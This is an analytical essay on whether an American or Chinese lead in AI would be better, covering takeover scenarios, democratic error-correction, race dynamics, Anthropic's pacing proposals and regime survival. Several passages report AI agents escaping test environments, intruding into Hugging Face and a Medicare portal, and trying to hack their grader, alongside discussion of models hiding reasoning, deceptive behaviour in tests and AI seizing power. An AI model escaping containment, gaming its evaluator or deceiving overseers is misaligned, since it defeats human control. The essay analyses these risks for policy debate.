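In the Forethought essay from the last section, Davidson takes the view that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. This view depends on what kind of person or AI system would seize power. Such a person is unlikely to be typical of their country, so we could learn little about them from a survey of American or Chinese values. Davidson thinks they might act out of sadism or revenge, and MacAskill thinks a would-be world dictator would be more likely than the average person to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment.

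The same selection applies to AI, and Davidson admits that it could matter more because we know less about what future AI systems will value. But he thinks that whether an AI system seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts correction and respects rules. Developers might fail to train it to do either and still give it fairly kind goals. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the system didn't accept human control, but weaker evidence that it was cruel.

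Davidson also gives reasons against his conclusion. A ruler who already has total power and unlimited wealth has less to gain from treating people badly. Future AI systems may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done, with much less training in kindness. If such systems took over, they might fill the future with efficient activity that has little value for anyone.

When Davidson posted the Forethought essay on the forum LessWrong, several readers objected that it relies on alignment being easy. They argued that a capable AI system with almost any goal would behave kindly in training because that is rewarded, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what the system would do with power. Others pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers didn't intend. This is a serious problem for Davidson's argument, because much of it rests on how kind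 today's models are.

Another objection was that AI systems are much more likely than people to cause human extinction, since hardly any people want it. One reader replied that no human has ever been powerful enough to test that claim. Hitler needed other people to fight and work for him, but a dictator with advanced AI could replace nearly everyone. The objector answered that even a terrible dictatorship leaves people alive who might one day improve things, while extinction is final. That is a strong reason to prefer a human ruler if the dictatorship could end, but MacAskill's mechanisms weaken it, because an immortal ruler with citizens designed to be loyal might leave almost no chance of change.

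Readers also disagreed about how much of the universe a dictator's cruelty would affect. One suggested that power-hungry people care about what happens around them but rarely about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well. Another replied that a dictator who wanted to survive as long as possible would take those galaxies for their energy. One reader doubted that control by even the US government would be good.

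If an American or Chinese lead in AI could end in one person's rule, the chance of that could matter more than the differences between the two countries' values. Suppose the future is worth 0.5 under either country's ordinary government and 0.1 under anyone who seizes power. If the chance of a seizure is 20% when country A leads and 30% when country B leads, the expected value of the future is 0.42 if A leads and 0.38 if B leads. A's lead is better in this example only because a seizure of power is less likely.

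## The case that democracies should lead

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI want this mainly because it is a democracy. They think a democracy would coerce people less over the next decade and make better decisions about the long run. The evidence for these two claims is different, and someone could accept the first without the second.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that democracies should lead in AI. So did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in 2025 that whoever leads will shape whether AI promotes the rule of law or repression.

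### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (14 May 2026) describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In the scenario it prefers, the US government has stopped chip smuggling, blocked Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, acted against distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. Democracies use that time to set the rules for AI, and the lead also gives the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

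In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for this gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Cheap Chinese models running in Chinese-built data centres spread through poorer countries, which gives the Chinese Communist Party influence there.

Most estimates put China about six months behind in late 2026, and Anthropic wants a lead two to four times as long. It thinks this is possible because China is short of chips, and cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More computing power also lets a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms, so a lead in chips could become a growing lead in models.

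Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks there are many more than two possible futures. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he says China could keep pace in AI without authoritarian rule spreading around the world. He also doubts that China would put AI to use faster, since its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding has studied more than ten technologies with uses as wide as AI's and found that they take decades to change economies and armies. Electricity changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead in 2028 will decide little, and chip controls will have given China a reason to build its own chip industry in the meantime.

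One reader replied that Ding doesn't take seriously how fast AI might improve. Very fast improvement would weaken the comparison with electricity, but armies would still need time to reorganise around the new systems. Anthropic, however, thinks a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks, and the case for securing a lead by 2028 depends heavily on whether that is right.

### Less repression in the next decade

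Amodei's main fear is that autocrats will use AI to replace the people who might refuse their orders. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives examples of what such AI could do. An AI system could read a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. A personal AI assistant could learn about someone over years and gradually shape their opinions. Armed drones could follow every citizen.

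Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat because it combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against ethnic minorities. StratNews Global's *China's intelligence chief outlines hardline five year security plan* reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wants to modernise his ministry with AI and real-time surveillance platforms. This is good evidence that the Party would use better AI to expand surveillance.

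It is less clear how much of this an American lead would prevent. Even in Anthropic's preferred scenario, China gets the American capabilities of 2028 a year or two later, and a government probably doesn't need the world's best model to read its citizens' messages. Amodei warns that several powers too evenly matched to conquer one another could each still repress their own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A lead would therefore bring lasting help to people in China only if democracies used it to change how China is governed, or at least to restrain its government. Amodei hopes that a dominant democratic coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also suggests that powerful AI may make autocracy unacceptable everywhere, as the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable.

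A simpler reason for people outside China to want democracies ahead is that a lead could stop China from dominating them. But a democracy could also misuse the power that lets it resist China. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious threat and compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He argues that they should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rule helps only while a democracy remains democratic enough to follow it.

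Less repression over the next decade would be a large benefit, but it may be weak evidence about the far future. OscarD thinks some common reasons for disliking the Party are less decisive in the long term than they seem. That conclusion depends on a roughly utilitarian view, in which what matters is well-being. Someone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake would judge a future led by the Party more harshly.

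### Correcting mistakes

One long-run argument is that democracies are better at finding and fixing their own mistakes. Voters can dismiss a government that fails, and opposition parties and newspapers gain by exposing its failures. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that democratic institutions could keep correcting errors in the far future, and that markets could keep encouraging innovation. On this view, people should adapt existing institutions instead of designing radically new ones.

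China's history gives this argument some support. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) recounts how Mao Zedong's political campaigns led to tens of millions of deaths, and how schools and universities closed across the country during the Cultural Revolution. Deng Xiaoping came to power in 1978 and made science and technology central to development. Over about four decades, the economy grew roughly a hundredfold. The Party corrected a disastrous mistake only under a new ruler, and that kind of correction might never come under a ruler who never died.

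Elections mainly correct mistakes that voters notice and care about. Future people, animals and digital minds (AI systems or simulated people that might have experiences) can't vote anywhere. If a democracy created billions of digital workers who suffered but made everyone else rich, its voters might see nothing to correct. In their Forethought paper on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar accept that most beings who matter morally would have no representation under a coalition of democracies, or even under a democracy of the whole world.

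A defender of democracy can reply that people in democracies are free to campaign for those without votes. Enslaved people in the British colonies had no vote, yet campaigners helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery there in 1833. Such a campaign would be much harder in China, where, as Bequelin notes, the authorities consistently prevent independent organising. Free speech gives those without votes a better chance, but nobody knows how much better. Democracies still allow factory farming, despite decades of campaigns against it.

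Free debate might also help people find better values before they make permanent decisions. Some philosophers want a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill's related idea of *viatopia* is a society well placed to reach a very good future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would be. *Liberalism Forever* warns that both proposals sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. For example, someone would need a great deal of power to stop people from making irreversible choices before the reflection was over.

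MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the coalition could govern its AI project under a temporary agreement that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years. The satellite organisation Intelsat began in a similar way. The members could design permanent institutions later, with help from advanced AI. This would let them correct early mistakes, as long as whoever controlled the AI when the agreement expired was willing to renegotiate.

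### How many people have a say

MacAskill and Hadshar also compare how many people different arrangements would represent. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds eight *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten). Going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more, or nearly two if the starting point is exactly a hundred million. They conclude that avoiding autocracy does far more for moral diversity than including every country would. They also worry that a worldwide electorate might be more willing to accept a strong leader.

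A democracy of a hundred million people represents eight orders of magnitude more people than a one-party state only if one person rules that state alone. If a thousand officials had real influence there, the difference would be five orders of magnitude. An American project whose AI obeyed only the president would do no better than a dictatorship by this measure.

The number of people in a group is also a poor measure of how many moral views the group holds. A thousand people chosen at random would probably hold most of the common views in a country of a hundred million, so the first thousand may add more diversity than all the rest. A thousand officials who rose through the same party hold a much narrower range of views. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against one-person rule, but a weaker one for preferring an American lead to a Chinese one.

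Moral diversity could matter in the long run because it makes *moral trade* possible, in which parties with different values bargain so that each gets more of what they think good. Without trade, spreading power is no better on average than picking a dictator at random, though it is less risky. Suppose that only 10% of people have values that would make the future very good. If everyone controls an equal share of resources, those values guide 10% of resources. A random dictator has a 10% chance of holding those values and applying them to all resources, so the expected share is also 10%.

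With trade, the share could be much larger. Suppose the 10% care about what happens in distant galaxies, while most other people care about what happens near Earth. The minority could give up its claims near Earth in return for a larger share of those galaxies, and might end up directing 60% of all resources. In *How to make the future better*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that a dictator probably won't have good moral views, and that there would then be "no one else to trade with".

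But a democratic majority can ban what a minority values. It might outlaw settling other galaxies, for example, and the minority would get nothing. With trade, democracy still does better than a random dictator unless the chance of such a ban is above 83%, because 60% × (1 − 0.83) is about 10%. Without trade, any chance of a ban makes democracy worse. The case for bargaining therefore depends on limits on the majority, such as courts and constitutional rights, as well as on votes.

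The democratic side also replies that dictators aren't chosen at random, and that people who seize power are likely to be worse than average. If only 1% of them had the good values, democracy would do better even without trade, unless the chance of a ban was above 90%. These numbers are only examples, but the argument can hold even when the risk of majority oppression is fairly high.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that philosophical progress might go wrong more easily in a decentralised, competitive world, and that people could miss opportunities far more valuable than ordinary trades. If competition rewards the groups that grow fastest, people may have little time to ask whether growth is worth having. Both democracies and competing dictatorships would face this problem, but a single secure ruler might avoid it.

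### How democracies treat other countries

Good government at home doesn't guarantee good conduct abroad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes this objection to Amodei, who concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's repression. "Authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own citizens, but other countries need to know whether it will attack or coerce them. A democratic government answers to its own voters, not to foreigners. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B., writing as a citizen of neither China nor the United States, asks whether anyone has justified assuming that American control would be better.

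In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Chinese scholars Yao Xu and Guo Borui find this difference in Amodei's own proposals. They point out that he wants to ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, although the danger doesn't stop at the border. They also describe a US Commerce Department order of 12 June that required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the company couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones, it disabled the models for everyone.

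Anthropic answers the first objection by saying that Chinese repression already affects other countries. It says the Party hacks foreign governments and companies, and exports surveillance technology that helps autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Ding is sceptical that such exports make countries authoritarian. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who note that the internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. They see no more reason to expect Chinese internet technology to increase repression where governments haven't already chosen it. But Anthropic could be right that better tools make existing autocracies harder to remove, even if they create no new ones.

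Democratic values don't spread automatically with American technology. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) recalls that American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a tool of censorship. He thinks American AI may be weakening democracy at home through deepfakes and political manipulation. China, by contrast, requires its most advanced AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". Drexel wants the United States to decide what democratic AI should do and then deliberately spread AI that does it. If he is right, a lead in capability alone won't make AI serve democratic values.

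In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei responds to foreigners who fear American power by proposing a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. Less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally every country would eventually join. MacAskill and Hadshar add that if one member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

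A coalition with these protections would give foreigners better reasons for trust than an American lead alone. But the protections would come from an agreement among the coalition's members, which a chip ban doesn't create. The United States could extend its lead and then keep control for itself.

### What Chinese officials and scholars want from AI

In public, Chinese leaders present AI as a source of growth that all countries should share. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI must always remain under human control, and that its development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country". He asked governments to protect the diversity of civilisations and to oppose putting one country's security above that of others. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and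 seminars over five years. He also celebrated the founding of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Renmin University of China (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

This has been China's official position for some time. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an international public good. *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (November 2026) again describes AI as an engine of growth and calls for an open ecosystem for innovation.

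In his July speech, Xi was addressing foreign governments, whose support China wants. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes the speech as diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. Officials writing for Chinese readers emphasize power and control more. *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) includes a translated article in which Chen Yixin warns that hostile forces use deepfakes and AI-generated text to threaten China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (MLex, 2026) reports that Chen also wrote about military AI in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal.

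Bequelin explains both concerns through Chinese history. Science and technology helped rescue China from foreign aggression and internal collapse, and the Party needs to keep control of a vast, fast-changing society. Bequelin finds no force there strong enough to counterbalance the state, and the constitution rules out any challenge to the Party's monopoly on power.

The diversity Xi promises is between countries, so it would protect Chinese culture from American chatbots but not Chinese people who disagree with their government. If Beijing kept all its promises, governments with different values could still bargain with one another, but people inside China would have little room to dissent or change their country's values. Those promises might matter more to someone in a third country than how China treats its own citizens, provided China still had reasons to keep its word once it was far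 ahead.

Chinese criticism of the American position is mostly about motives. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) calls the 2028 paper lobbying by a company whose expensive models face cheaper Chinese competition. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that an account tied to Chinese state television accused the United States of turning its own safety boundaries into "the default rules for the entire world". The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the 2028 paper came out during President Trump's visit to China and a debate in Congress over chip controls. That timing gives the charge of lobbying some support. But a company can profit from a policy that is also good for the world, and Science and Technology Daily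 explicitly leaves aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals.

### Letting neither country lead

Some people would prefer neither country to lead. Drexel notes that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for only four years, and he thinks diplomacy did more than nuclear superiority for its success in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limit the testing and spread of nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would have expected in 1945. Drexel wants the United States to lead the design of similar controls for AI, so he hopes for shared rules over which it has more influence than others.

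Amodei's worry about *Nineteen Eighty-Four* applies here too. An equal balance of power might prevent conquest but still leave more than a billion people under an autocracy they could never remove. MacAskill and Hadshar also think a fully global project is unlikely, because the United States would have to give up too much power. If others pushed hard for one, the United States might go ahead alone. Within a coalition of democracies, they would fix each country's share of the votes, based partly on population, so that no country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

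Rejecting the chip ban wouldn't by itself produce shared control. It would probably leave China less far behind the United States, but the two governments would still have to agree on common rules. Anthropic thinks China is more likely to cooperate on safety when it is far behind. Ding thinks tighter chip controls would undermine that cooperation, especially if monitoring devices on the chips turned out to be a good way to verify an agreement.

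## Losing control of AI, and what racing does to that risk

A government's good values matter little if it loses control of its AI. In the simple model, q is the chance that people keep control of AI. Trying to change which country leads can alter q in two ways: one country may be more careful with dangerous systems than the other, and the attempt to win may make every developer hurry, whoever ends up ahead.

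### Which government would be more careful

Even someone who thinks badly of the Chinese Communist Party has a reason to trust it to guard against losing control of AI. The Party is determined to keep power, so it has a strong motive to stop any AI system that it can't control and that would therefore threaten its rule. Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, made this point on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The Party can also put its officials inside companies and order a laboratory to stop without waiting for a new law.

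The two presidents' public statements fit this view. Xi says AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China has also sometimes put other goals ahead of faster AI. When the United States lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing turned them down and prioritised its own chip industry. Chinese courts have protected workers from dismissal when AI takes over their jobs, and the government publicised the rulings even though they make AI less profitable.

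But neither of these cases is about loss of control. A government might refuse foreign chips because it wants to win a longer race with its own, or because it doesn't expect very powerful AI soon. The refusal was also partial or temporary, since Nvidia still sells less advanced chips in China. The court rulings suggest the Party worries about unemployment, a much more familiar danger. And because China has been behind, its government has never had to choose between keeping a lead and making a system safer.

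A government can't stop a dangerous system if nobody tells it about the danger. Before the Chernobyl disaster, Soviet officials kept quiet about known flaws in the reactor design. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the virus that caused Covid-19. A Chinese engineer who noticed a model hiding its behaviour would have to report it privately to superiors, who might not want to hear about a problem that would delay their project. An American engineer could also go to a journalist or a member of Congress.

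Over the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) lists several other intrusions, including one into a non-public Medicare statistics portal, and notes that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. The public therefore knows that American laboratories have failed to contain their systems. If no similar reports came from China, that could mean that Chinese developers were more careful, that their weaker models caused less trouble, or that people were afraid to report incidents.

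Tests of the models don't clearly favor American or Chinese ones either. Some people worry that censorship teaches Chinese models to deceive, and an audit of DeepSeek found that politically sensitive facts often appeared in the model's private reasoning but not in its answers. Yet in a recent comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the only American ones compared, had rates of 47% and 59%. In an older test based on a game with hidden roles, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, ahead of GPT-4o and all the Chinese models. These tests didn't cover the strongest current models, and a model that lies in a game may behave well elsewhere.

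American laboratories seem to put more work into safety and publish more about it. Amodei claims that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", but the summer's incidents show that "carefully preventing" overstates what US companies are doing. In the worked example, China's caution would outweigh the difference in institutions only if it removed nearly all of the risk. The evidence here doesn't support so large a difference in risk between the two countries, in either direction.

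### The Manhattan Trap

Racing could lower q even if both countries were equally careful. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it dangerous. They accept these assumptions only for the sake of argument and work out what else would follow.

The case for racing mainly assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, the military part of a decisive strategic advantage. Its military power would have to grow too fast for rivals to keep up, and its AI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The case also assumes that governments understand this and care most about their own survival, since a government that had never thought about superintelligence would have no reason to race.

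But then China's government would understand that an American superintelligence could leave it defenceless. It might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. It might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but the project would need enormous amounts of energy and equipment, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might expect to win the race, but the race would have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack.

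If AI advanced fast enough to give one state the power to defeat any army, loss of control would be both worse and more likely. Such a system could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Safety methods that worked on one generation of systems might fail on the next, with little time to invent new ones. A race would also move people and computing power from safety research to making systems more capable. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people directing it could use it for a coup.

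Many people accept that racing is dangerous but think it is unavoidable. Katzke and Futerman disagree, and use a simple game to explain why. These are one state's payoffs in their example:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

In this game, called a *trust dilemma*, each state does best by doing whatever the other does. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11%. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for holding back alone. If that payoff were −50 instead of 0, p would have to be above 86%. Reliable inspections would then matter a great deal, because they could make each side confident enough to hold back.

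If a state would rather race alone than have both sides hold back, for example because racing alone is worth 12, then racing is its better choice whatever the rival does, as in a *prisoner's dilemma*. A government might have this preference if it was sure it could control superintelligence and wanted to dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman's hope for cooperation therefore depends on both governments believing in the dangers the two writers describe.

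They also show how a government that cares most about its own security could take a risk that is bad for everyone. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It will build, because it prefers a 10% chance of disaster to a 20% chance. But if a Chinese system were also 10% likely to escape control, the chance of losing control without an American project would be only 2%, so the decision to build would make loss of control five times as likely.

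Some policies that favour the United States avoid the trap. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can try to keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But doubt that superintelligence would be decisive is not enough alone to defeat their argument. If you think there is only a 30% chance that it would be, the expected benefit of coming first shrinks, but so does the danger of an attack.

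Their optimism about inspections has held up less well. They expected inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI easily. That would be much harder in 2026, because the most likely builders are companies that sell AI to the public and use the same models to develop the next ones.

### When a lead buys time

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the dangers of a race and argue that the leader should get far enough ahead to be able to slow down. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series, Aschenbrenner says the greatest risks come from a tight race, in which each side abandons caution because it fears the other. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei gave the same reason for staying ahead of China.

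The risk depends partly on how the leader widens the gap. Suppose American laboratories will reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and Chinese laboratories in 30. A chip ban that delays China by six months gives the Americans 12 months, instead of six, to make their systems safe before China gets there. A subsidy that speeds up the Americans by six months also widens the gap to 12 months, but China still arrives at month 30, so the total time is unchanged and the Americans spend more of it with dangerous systems already running.

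That could still help if stronger models teach researchers more about safety. Amodei thinks working on the alignment risks of 2023's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he finds today's models extremely informative. If he is right, a month of safety work achieves more late in the process than early on, and even a subsidy could raise q, provided the leader actually stopped to do the work.

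The leading country may not stop, because its laboratories also compete with one another. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports Amodei's view that a few months at most usually separate the American companies from one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company that used a six-month national lead for safety work would probably fall behind its American competitors long before China caught up. A lead over China therefore gives time for safety work only if the American companies agree to slow down together or the government makes them.

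A large American lead, which the United States might see as a safety margin, could also make China fear that its chance to act is running out. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. This is the Manhattan Trap again, and it is most dangerous when China believes the lead will soon become decisive. If China expects to live with a moderate American lead, as it does now, it has much less reason to attack, and the United States can use the time that lead provides.

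### Slowing down while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei seeks both a slower race and an American lead. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

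Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Until that coordination works, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He therefore asks the United States to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

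Amodei says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but he estimates that the lead over China is usually no more than six to 12 months. The rest has to come from tighter chip controls or an agreement with China, and pursuing one could make the other harder. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's essay fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They think the United States should use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. If chip controls are part of that threat, the United States would have to be willing to relax them in return for Chinese restraint, which might shrink its lead.

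Bauschard makes a different objection, that Amodei warns AI may escape human control but assumes, when he writes about China, that the same systems will obey their governments. One answer is that a careful person can worry about both possibilities. But the more likely loss of control is, the less it matters which government the systems were supposed to obey, and the more of its lead a country should be willing to give up for safety. Amodei doesn't say how much of the lead he would give up if China refused to slow down.

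Other critics, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think he would give up too much. Parrack replies that America's real advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American laboratory could then match the Chinese one's research with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security or paying customers. That margin would shrink if China pooled its chips in one project or if export controls failed.

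Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would change the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, which is tiny next to a tenfold advantage in computing power. That estimate doesn't cover a long slowdown. The essay *America First* suggests, in an openly speculative argument, that even a slowdown by the United States alone might preserve its lead if foreign developers depend on what American models have already shown to be possible. If that is right, Chinese progress would slow when American progress did, and Amodei's two aims would conflict much less.

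### What has happened since September

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI backed Amodei's call within hours, according to Parekh, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it and Washington called it a hoax. On 25 September, during Xi's state visit, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which schedule the next exchange for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That might reduce the danger of a war over AI, but it doesn't limit what either country can build.

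Four days later, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House that didn't require them to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

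In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI, while keeping the chip controls. According to Parekh, the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Whether it will keep to these measures if its competitors pull ahead depends partly on how trustworthy the company is.

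Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so waits of 14 days each would add up to only 12 weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, but agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Both support the three chip bills before Congress. For them the chip ban is partly a way to make a slowdown feasible, so its effect on q depends on whether the slowdown happens.

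### Evidence about a particular push

Nobody could directly observe a change in q as small as the one that decided the worked example, but some observable signs would suggest which way q was moving.

If Congress passes the chip ban, outside evaluators could check whether American companies then test new models for longer before using them and put a larger share of their computing power into safety. If testing times got shorter even as the lead over China grew, competition among American companies would probably be determining how fast they move, and the ban would have done little for safety. Subsidies need a stricter test, because any extra caution they lead to has to make up for reaching dangerous systems sooner.

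Anthropic's delay may give some idea of how much extra time helps. If its next model breaks out of fewer tests than equally capable models from companies that didn't wait, extra time probably raises q. This would be weak evidence, because it would come from only one company, and Anthropic is also moving staff and changing its security during the same months.

China's response would matter as much. It would be a bad sign if the government pooled the country's chips in a crash programme, told its laboratories to skip safety tests or prepared to cut off Taiwan's chip exports. If it reported accidents through the new channel and let foreign experts test unreleased models, there would be more reason to think that both countries could be cautious while America led. Those tests would also help show which country's developers are more careful, especially if American companies let Chinese experts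 run the same tests on American models.

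## How long political systems and their values last

A country can keep control of its AI and still have a different kind of government by the time anyone makes lasting decisions. In the simple model, s is the chance that the leading actor's present institutions still govern at that point. The worked example set s at 0.5 without evidence. Some historical evidence exists, because political scientists have recorded how nearly every country has chosen its rulers since about 1800.

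### From a yearly risk to a chance of survival

If a political system has the same chance h of ending in any year, its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−ht).

| Yearly risk (h) | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 67% | 37% | 14% |
| 4% | 45% | 14% | 2% |

These differences affect whether the push in the worked example, which makes A slightly more likely to lead, does good on balance. If s is 82%, it does as long as it lowers the chance of keeping control of AI by less than about 1.2 percentage points. If s is 37%, the limit is about 0.6 points. So the date of the lasting decisions matters as well as the yearly risk. If AI advances fast enough for people to make those decisions within 20 years, s is at least two thirds for any yearly risk up to 2%.

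Real risks also change over time. Suppose a country in a political crisis has a yearly risk of 3% for ten years and 0.5% after that. Its chance of surviving 50 years is 61%, the same as with a steady risk of 1%. But its chance of surviving the first ten years is only 74%, compared with 90% at the steady rate. Someone who expects AI to determine the long-run future soon should therefore care more about a country's politics today than about its long-run average risk.

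### How often governments fail

Researchers disagree about what counts as a democracy. *A Complete Dataset of Political Regimes, 1800-2007* (Boix, Miller and Rosato) counts a country as a democracy if voters choose the executive directly or through a legislature, elections are free and fair, and most adult men can vote. By this test, Britain became a democracy only in 1885, and Germany in 1919. Other databases give each country a score, and researchers say a democracy has broken down when its score falls below some cut-off.

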